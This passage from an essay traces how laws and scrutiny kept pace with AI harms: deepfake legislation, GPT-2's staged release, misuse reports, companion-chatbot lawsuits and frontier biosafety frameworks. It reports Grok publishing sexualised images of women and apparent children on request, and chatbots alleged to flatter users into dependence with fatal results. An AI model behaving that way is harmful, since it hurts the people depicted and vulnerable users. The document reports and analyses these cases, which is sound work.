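| January 2018 | FakeApp | Anyone with a powerful PC | Hundreds or thousands of pictures of the person |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Anyone with a powerful PC | A typed description, plus a few photographs if the person was not famous |
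| December 2025 | Grok on X | Users of X | One photograph and a typed request |

The number of pictures needed affected who the victims were. Cole told NPR (2018) that celebrities and pornographic performers were easy targets because so many images of them were public. Vice's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI-Assisted Porn* reports that some Reddit users made videos of former girlfriends from high school, but they had to find enough pictures first. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude removed that obstacle by producing a nude picture of a woman from a single photograph. The full version cost $50, the price the Senate committee had mentioned in 1996. Its maker withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies and imitations followed.

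### The Pentagon and the law professors

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began looking for ways to detect faked pictures before the word "deepfake" existed. In 2015 it asked for proposals for a programme called Media Forensics, and work began the following year. Intelligence analysts were relying more and more on pictures and videos from the internet, and checking each one for tampering took an expert. DARPA wanted software to do this automatically.

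Organised attention therefore came well before general availability, which refutes the strong claim that scrutiny arrives only after a capability threshold is crossed. The Senate held its hearing 21 years before FakeApp, and DARPA's programme began about two years before it. But DARPA was working on the narrow problem of detection. Detection software helps an analyst who needs to know whether a missile launch is real. It does much less for a woman whose colleagues have watched a pornographic video with her face in it, because the video can humiliate her even if they know it is fake.

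Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, American law professors, took a broader view in *Deep Fakes*, an article they first posted in July 2018, six months after FakeApp appeared. It covered sexual exploitation and blackmail as well as elections, diplomacy and national security. They also described a "liar's dividend", which lets a guilty person dismiss a genuine recording as a fake once people know that video can be faked. Kimbrough's lawyers had tried much the same defence 25 years earlier.

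### Pornography online, elections in the headlines

Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold detection software, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, nearly double its count from late 2018. It classed 96% of them as pornography made without the subject's consent, and on the deepfake pornography sites it studied, all the subjects were women. Its main political examples were videos from Gabon and Malaysia that opponents called deepfakes but experts could not show to be fake.

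Much of the early public discussion was nevertheless about politics. Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018) introduced the Reddit videos by first discussing Facebook's struggle with false news stories. Broadly later described a similar panic, in which commentators asked what would happen to news and politics once video could no longer be trusted.

Journalists and legislators emphasized political deepfakes even though they knew from the first reports that the technology was being used for pornography. Timing probably explains much of this emphasis, since false stories about the 2016 US election were already a political issue and faked videos could easily seem like the next stage. The best-known demonstrations also used politicians. NPR described one in which researchers controlled the expressions of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in videos. Legislators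 had reason to imagine themselves as victims because there is plenty of footage of them as well.

Many commentators put elections first, although thousands of women had already been depicted in pornographic deepfakes and the harm to elections was still a prediction. Their argument was respectable, since counting videos doesn't measure harm and one convincing fake just before a close election could affect a whole country. Even so, their priorities suggest that they took the abuse of women less seriously than a danger to politicians.

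State legislators were more balanced in addressing both intimate images and elections. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) lists Virginia, Texas and California as the first states with deepfake laws, all passed in 2019. Virginia added faked images to its existing law against sharing intimate pictures without consent. Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. California passed one law of each kind. Public Citizen's *Tracker* dates the Texas law to June and California's election law to October, less than two years after FakeApp. That is quick for a legislature, and it was three years before image generators made faking easy.

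In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. American officials had been expecting an election deepfake, and federal regulators could respond without a deepfake law because a 1991 statute already restricted calls that use an "artificial" voice. The Federal Communications Commission settled the uncertainty about the statute's scope 18 days after the calls, when it ruled that "artificial" voices included those made by AI. The case is a strong example of Bennett Moses's point that old law can cover a new technology.

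### Why 2024?

State legislators introduced an average of 28 deepfake bills a year from 2019 to 2023, then 294 by June 2024, according to Yanora (2024) in *Ballotpedia launches Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Legislation Tracker*. Ballotpedia's later figures imply that states enacted about 31 deepfake laws from 2019 to 2023 and nearly 80 in 2024. By July 2026, 49 states had at least one deepfake law, and 87% of the laws dated from 2024 or later, according to Ryan (2026) in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*.

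| States with a law on | June 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 29 | 32 | 45 | 48 |
| Political deepfakes | 17 | 21 | 28 | 33 |

The 87% partly reflects how Ballotpedia counts. Ballotpedia acknowledges that states have had laws on computer-generated images of minors since the 1990s, but its tracker includes such laws only if legislators introduced them in 2019 or later. Adding the older ones would lower the share. The definition of a deepfake bill also varies. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo analysed 319 state bills proposed from 2019 to 2024, whereas Ballotpedia's figures total more than 430 by mid-2024. Both counts show a surge in 2024, so the surge is probably real.

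FakeApp was six years old by then, so general availability alone cannot explain the timing. A presidential election was coming, and the New Hampshire calls had just shown what a faker could do. But states enacted 64 deepfake laws by 10 July 2025, compared with 52 by the same date in 2024. If the election had been the main cause, the number should have fallen. Of the 64 laws, 42 dealt with sexual deepfakes and only eight with political ones. Part of the increase came from states such as Texas, whose legislature meets only in odd-numbered years. In 2026, however, the number was still 58 by late July, so the increase lasted beyond a single year.

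A more likely cause is that the image generators of 2022, and the cheap apps that followed, changed who the victims were. In October 2023 girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys in their year had made fake nude pictures of them, and similar reports came from schools around the country. In January 2024 users of X shared sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, and one picture had about 47 million views before the site removed it. That August San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudification" sites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, and said the sites had received 200 million visits in six months.

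Actresses had been victims of deepfakes since 2017, but few legislatures had responded. State legislators find parents from the local school much harder to ignore than a Reddit forum. The capability that prompted most of the legislation was therefore probably the one that arrived in 2022, about two years before most of the laws.

### Political deepfakes in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a fake campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* covers what happened next in the case.

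One of the laws, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote and, in some cases, the 60 days after. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it within about two weeks. He accepted that deepfakes were a significant risk but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" because it would also stifle jokes. In August 2025 he blocked it permanently under the First Amendment.

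The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label such content. Mendez ruled that California could not enforce it against X or the video site Rumble, because Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress passed that federal statute in 1996, the same year as the Child Pornography Prevention Act. An old law that covers a new technology can prevent new regulation as well as make it unnecessary.

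California has appealed. Hawaii's election law has also failed in court, according to Public Citizen. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* explains that most states allow a political deepfake if it carries a disclaimer, but Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive ones even with a disclaimer. Those four laws look the most vulnerable because they leave no lawful way to publish such a video.

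*Ashcroft* suggests why laws on sexual deepfakes should fare better in court than laws on political ones. Kennedy distinguished morphed pictures from wholly invented ones because morphed pictures affect the interests of real children. A sexual deepfake of an adult also has an identifiable victim. A political deepfake may well damage a candidate, but the usual argument for banning it is that it might mislead voters, which is a prediction about how other people will react. Early concern about elections therefore produced the laws that American courts are least willing to uphold.

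### Rules for the companies

Three Chinese government agencies issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated and AI-edited media, on 25 November 2022, and the rules took effect in January 2023. Companies that offer such tools must label output that could mislead people, check users' identities and tell users to get consent before they edit someone's face or voice. The rules came five years after AI face swaps appeared, but only three months after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The agencies had published a draft in January 2022, seven months before that release.

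This is good evidence that a government can write rules as fast as the technology develops. But the agencies could move quickly partly because no legislature had to vote and nobody could realistically challenge them on free speech grounds. The same rules require companies to keep to the "correct political direction", and requiring them to identify every user helps censors as much as it helps victims.

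US senators considered their first bills mentioning deepfakes in 2018, but Congress passed no general ban on publishing sexual deepfakes until the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, campaigned for it after a classmate made nude deepfakes of her when she was 14. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress gave websites a year to prepare for the removal rule.

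Around the start of 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs other people had posted, and Grok published the results as replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and EU regulators opened investigations under existing online safety laws.

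The removal rule in the Take It Down Act did not apply until May 2026, and it would have been poorly suited to X even if it had applied earlier. Congress wrote it for cases in which a person makes an image, a website hosts it and the victim asks for its removal. At X, the same group of companies supplied the tool, made the image and published it. A victim could ask for one image to be removed while other users were prompting the tool for more.

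The EU responded with a rule aimed at the tools. For deepfakes, its AI Act as adopted in 2024 only required people and companies to disclose that the content was artificial, which does little to help someone shown in a fake nude picture. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, a few weeks before the Grok scandal, did not include a ban on nudification apps. The European Parliament and the member states added one, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It has applied since 2 December 2026, almost nine years after FakeApp and seven years after DeepNude, but only 11 months after the Grok scandal.

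## Misuse of text generators, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Most rules on deepfakes came after people had been hurt, but some of those working on text generators tried to anticipate the harm. They listed likely abuses while the programs still wrote badly, and in 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model because of concerns about misuse.

### A forecast for five years

In February 2017 researchers met at Oxford University to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the report that followed a year later, covered only technology that already worked in a laboratory or seemed plausible within five years. Its forecast therefore ran until early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

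Much of Brundage and colleagues' reasoning concerned the cost of labour. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches each victim and writes them a personal email, succeeds more often than sending everybody the same message, but reaches far fewer people. A program that did the research and writing would remove that limit, and the fraudster wouldn't need to speak the victim's language. They described a similar change in politics, with messages written for individual voters in swing districts. They also thought programs might imitate people's voices, pose as someone else in a video call, and win people's trust through long conversations.

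*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presents its scenarios, including one in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry, as illustrations rather than definitive forecasts. It doesn't assign them probabilities, so nobody can properly score their accuracy. The report considers only deliberate attacks and notes that earlier work had paid more attention to unintended harms such as algorithmic bias.

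Brundage and colleagues also suggested exploring ways for AI researchers to be less open, such as assessing the risks of a result before publishing it, or keeping a program on their own computers and licensing access to it. OpenAI tried both within two and a half years. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, also signed the company's announcement of GPT-2.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

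On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for a page or more. On familiar topics, about half of its attempts were good, but it also made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". These included misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and expected that other researchers could reproduce the model. In May it adopted a staged release plan, under which it would release each larger version after people had had time to study the previous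 one.

The table shows the four versions. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University.

| Released | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
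| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI took the small gain between the last two versions as a reason to release the largest. Judging by the scores, holding it back also seems to have achieved little, because from August anyone could download a version that readers found almost as believable.

OpenAI reported in August that, in an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had helped choose the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 could reliably write credible articles unaided.

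Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts and found that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but it had already estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. With a 5% false-positive rate, a detector would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written texts.

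OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019) and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) thought that press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, and that the participants didn't understand the technology well enough to do much with it.

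### Hype or practice

Many AI researchers disliked the decision from the start. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and newspapers did run stories about an AI too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at Nvidia, complained that the company was spreading fear and stopping other scientists from checking its work. Others pointed out that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published.

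The secrecy didn't last either. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two recent Brown University graduates put online their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 worth of free computing.

Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which chose a staged release for its own text generator. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave the best defence of OpenAI's decision in the same article, arguing that if researchers ever build far more capable AI, they will need past examples of how to handle risky research, and somebody has to create the first ones.

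The critics were right about GPT-2. No wave of misuse followed the Brown version in August or the full release in November, which counts against the defense that OpenAI's slow release prevented misuse. The model was probably too unreliable to interest propagandists who could hire writers. Clark's argument still holds, because practice can be useful even when the danger isn't real yet.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did influence some later releases. Stability AI at first offered Stable Diffusion only on its own servers in 2022, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, describes OpenAI's aim as giving society time to adapt, and proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access to new models. However, OpenAI's nine-month delay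 was short compared with the three years that legislators had anyway between the full release of GPT-2 and the release of ChatGPT.

### From a waiting list to a free chatbot

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but did not release the model. From June 2020, approved customers could send it text over the internet and pay for the replies. This made commercial sense, and OpenAI also argued that it could cut off customers who misused the model, which it couldn't do if they had downloaded it.

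Gated access also let OpenAI see how people used its models. In March 2022 it wrote that its safeguards had focused on misuses it expected, such as misleading political content. It had also had to deal with spam advertising dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies, which had been less prominent in its early risk assessments.

Meanwhile, other researchers were compiling longer lists of risks. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from datasets too big for anyone to inspect, and produce fluent text in which readers see meaning that isn't there. Gebru had lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. A year later, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed 21 risks in six groups. Deliberate misuse was only one group,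 and another covered people who treat a chatbot as human and so rely on it too much or tell it too much.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to anyone who opened a free account, without a staged release or a waiting list. Four months later, when Congress had barely begun holding hearings on AI, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's personal information and had not told them about it, that ChatGPT produced false statements about them, and that the company did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service at the end of April, after adding a privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age question.

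The Italian regulators could act that quickly because the General Data Protection Regulation was already in force. Their reasons barely overlapped with the four misuses OpenAI had named in 2019.

### Which predictions came true

Since early 2024, OpenAI has published regular reports on people it has banned for misusing its models. These reports are the best record of what criminals and propagandists do with a chatbot, although OpenAI can only report the misuse it notices and has some interest in appearing to have it under control. The reports also don't cover people who run downloadable models on their own computers.

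The fraud that Brundage and colleagues expected has since appeared. The ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), include a job scam from Cambodia, fake applicants for real jobs and mass commenting from the Philippines. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) begin with romance scams. But the October 2025 report, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), found that such groups mostly added AI to their existing methods. AI saved them labour, as forecast, but did not change the crime very much.

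The forecasts about faked voices and faces were good. The fake Biden calls came in January 2024, and that same winter thieves stole about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with faked versions of his colleagues. Brundage and colleagues had described nearly the same trick six years earlier.

OpenAI's 2019 forecast was less accurate about propaganda, the misuse that worried the company most. Governments have tried to use text generators for it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills and that the company banned in 2026. Russians used ChatGPT to promote a fake think tank supposedly based in Israel, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concludes that even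 this elaborate campaign seems to have reached few people.

A Russian operation in Latin America did much better. In October 2026 OpenAI rated it Category 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians produced much of what the operators' research centre published.

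Propagandists need an audience, which a language model doesn't supply, and a shortage of text was probably never what held them back. Early warnings may also have made the prediction fail, since OpenAI might not have built a team to catch propagandists if nobody had worried about them. That could explain why operations on ChatGPT stay small, but not why propagandists haven't done much better with downloadable models, which nobody can switch off.

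The table sets the main forecasts beside the outcomes.

| Harm | Who foresaw it | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored scams | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Frequent, mostly as help for existing gangs |
| Impersonation by voice or video | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | False Biden calls and the Arup theft, 2024 |
| Mass propaganda | Brundage and colleagues, 2018; OpenAI, 2019 | Many operations, usually with small audiences |
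| Cheating on essays | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | A problem for schools within weeks of ChatGPT |
| Invented facts | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | A US court fined lawyers over invented cases, 2023 |
| Emotional dependence | Joseph Weizenbaum, 1976 | Lawsuits from 2024, laws from 2025 |

### A harm without an attacker

Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA in 1966. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions, without understanding them. Although his secretary had watched him write the program, she typed a few lines to it and then asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that brief contact with the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and he was appalled that some psychiatrists wanted to use such programs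 on patients.

His warning came 46 years before ChatGPT and was one of the earliest in any of these cases, yet the specialists in misuse still missed the harm. Brundage and colleagues did foresee chatbots that win people's trust through long conversations, but they imagined criminals using them. When a lonely person talks to a chatbot all night, neither that person nor the company selling the subscription is attacking anyone. In 2019 OpenAI listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the benefits of models like GPT-2.

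OpenAI's misuse reports have the same gap, because the company bans people for breaking its rules, and becoming emotionally attached to ChatGPT breaks none of them. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, each figure comes to about 1.2 million people. Not all of them came to harm, and some would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, but the numbers are far larger than any in the reports on propaganda.

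Early scrutiny can still do little for the people who get hurt if it is aimed at the wrong kind of harm. California's law on chatbots took effect in July 2019, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2. It prohibits using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot. The legislators were thinking of Russian accounts in the 2016 election. The law doesn't help someone who befriends a chatbot knowing that it is a program.

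It would be unfair to blame the forecasters too much. GPT-2 became incoherent after a page, so people were unlikely to fall in love with it, and Weizenbaum's book didn't suggest what legislators should put in a law. But Weidinger and colleagues listed the right kind of harm a year before ChatGPT, and regulators began to act on it soon after. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped the companion app Replika from using Italians' data, partly because the app could affect the moods of children and emotionally fragile people. This was eight weeks before the authority's order against ChatGPT, and both orders relied on existing data protection law.

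### Suits and laws

On 22 October 2024, about two years after the companion chatbot Character.AI became available to the public, Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that those words were speech. She let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned design defects, such as a lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the app.

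No court has since answered the speech question. Garcia and other families settled, and her case ended in October 2026. Moen (2026) surveyed the court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found that no court had yet held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

Even so, the suits seem to have changed the company's behaviour. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before California's new law took effect. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, which *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

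OpenAI now faces similar claims. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they argue that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and cite the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human feeling as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which is much older than chatbots.

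New laws came shortly after the first suits. Utah's HB 452 of March 2025 covers mental health chatbots, so it would not have applied to a teenager attached to a fictional character. California's SB 243, signed that October, addresses something closer to the harm Garcia alleged. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and to keep sexually explicit images from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

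Legislators have since quickly copied one another. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and that three of those laws were already in effect. All twelve require the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and the provider to have a procedure for suicidal users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

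Telling people that they are talking to a machine may do little to prevent attachment, since Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program. New York went further on 28 October 2026 with a law that regulates how a companion chatbot behaves towards anyone under 18. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that, from January, the chatbot may not claim to have emotions or a real relationship with the child, use flattery, or encourage secrecy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

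## Biological and cyber misuse, where thresholds were written in advance

New York's legislators could list unsafe chatbot behaviour because they already had descriptions of it from parents and lawsuits. With biological weapons, the first clear example could be an epidemic, so it would be far too dangerous to wait for one to learn what a rule should say. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published rules for what they will do if a future model can help someone make such a weapon or cause other catastrophic harm.

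These rules are if-then commitments, in which a company promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model has a stated capability. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that scrutiny follows capability, because the companies chose the thresholds before any of their models had reached them. However, a company can rewrite its own commitments.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic (2023) credits the approach to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI (2023) complained that research on catastrophic risks had fallen far short of what was needed. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. The details differ, but the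 steps are much the same:

1. The company names a dangerous capability. Anthropic's main biological threshold is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon.
2. It chooses tests that should show how close a model is to that capability.
3. It decides in advance which safeguards such a model would need, both against misuse by customers and against theft of the model itself.
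4. It tests each new model, and applies the safeguards once the tests can no longer show that the model falls short.

The last step depends on the difference between rule-out and rule-in tests. A rule-out test is fairly easy, and a model that fails it almost certainly lacks the capability. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it is good evidence of the capability, and it usually requires a trial with human volunteers. Most of the tests are rule-out tests, and passing one doesn't establish the capability, just as passing a written exam doesn't show that a student surgeon is ready to operate. A model can therefore pass every rule-out test without anyone knowing whether it is dangerous, and under the frameworks that uncertainty is enough to require safeguards.

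Anthropic borrowed its scale of AI Safety Levels from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Level 1 covered systems such as chess programs. Level 2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which could provide some information about weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic described the safeguards for level 3 in detail but left level 4 for later, because it did not know what such a model would be like. It promised to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model.

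The company writes down what it knows and sets a deadline for the rest, which is a sensible way to deal with Collingridge's dilemma. The 2023 policy also contained a much more demanding promise, which was to pause training whenever Anthropic's models were improving faster than its safeguards.

### Sixteen companies in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the commitments set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to say what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and pointed to the framework it had written in 2023.

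At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, which according to the UK government could include help with building biological or chemical weapons. The Paris summit ended without any such thresholds, so the ones companies were using in 2025 were those they had written themselves.

There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not done so by late April 2024. The Seoul commitments had no more legal force than that agreement. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes them as a private-sector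 proposal that nobody has enacted. They count as organised attention, which came early in this case, but not as binding rules.

### Early warnings about biology

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, which warned that software for finding new medicines could also propose large numbers of highly toxic molecules. In the paper, they acknowledged that they had not thought about misuse before. Urbina worked for a small American company that used such software. The company investigated this risk because a Swiss government laboratory had invited it to a conference on how new technology might affect weapons treaties, so arms control specialists raised the question before the company demonstrated the risk.

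Chatbots raised a different worry, that they might help people who know little biology. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour about causing a pandemic. The researchers found the answers alarmingly helpful, but they had no comparison group using only a search engine, so they couldn't tell how much the chatbots had added.

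Two studies in early 2024 compared people working with a language model to people working without one. Christopher Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked teams to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference in quality between the two sets of plans. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists and 50 students, half of them with access to GPT-4. The groups with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

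Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that early studies of this kind mostly tested planning and looking things up. The volunteers never had to make anything work in a laboratory.

### Safeguards without proof

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its level 3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its tests had given mixed results, as the table shows. The figures come from the system card, a report on testing that Anthropic published with the model.

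| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with volunteers | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the score without AI; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% points to it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |

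In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the first group an average of 25% and the second 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit, but the company thought it too close to rule the capability out. That was probably right, because the measurement was rough. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. If they were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so a trial of this size cannot distinguish an acceptable model from one well past the limit.

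The questions with images did not help either, because Anthropic's previous model had already beaten the experts on them. So had Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic released on the same day without the new safeguards. Passing one limit did not trigger anything by itself. Anthropic judged all the results together, which is reasonable, but the thresholds therefore left more to the company's discretion than the four steps suggest.

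According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also decided to be cautious before it had these results. It made that decision after launching the previous model, partly because it wanted to practise. Separate AI programs now read users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around them. More than 100 security controls protect the model against theft, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's computers, which would slow the theft of such a large file.

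OpenAI reached the same point eight weeks later. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks, and treated it as "High" capability in biology. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it, even if none looked important alone.

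Seven of the experts OpenAI consulted each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that had no safeguards. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still lack practical skill and judgement. It also made mistakes that could set a fairly experienced person back by months. They worried most about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

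One OpenAI employee said publicly that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological risks, agreed, and its *Risky Business* praises the classification as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. That August, OpenAI classified GPT-5 the same way, in almost the same words.

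Both companies' safeguards were working on the day the models became available to the public, so they did not lag behind release. In the cases of face recognition, copyright and deepfakes, nothing was in place nearly as early relative to release. However, the companies' safeguards protect only their own products. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the safeguards its developer built in.

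### A trial in a real laboratory

While OpenAI was preparing to release its agent, 153 people with little laboratory experience were starting work in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether AI helped beginners with practical laboratory work as well as written tasks. They randomly assigned the volunteers to two groups. One had only the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content turned off. The volunteers worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, doing harmless tasks that involve the same skills as making a virus.

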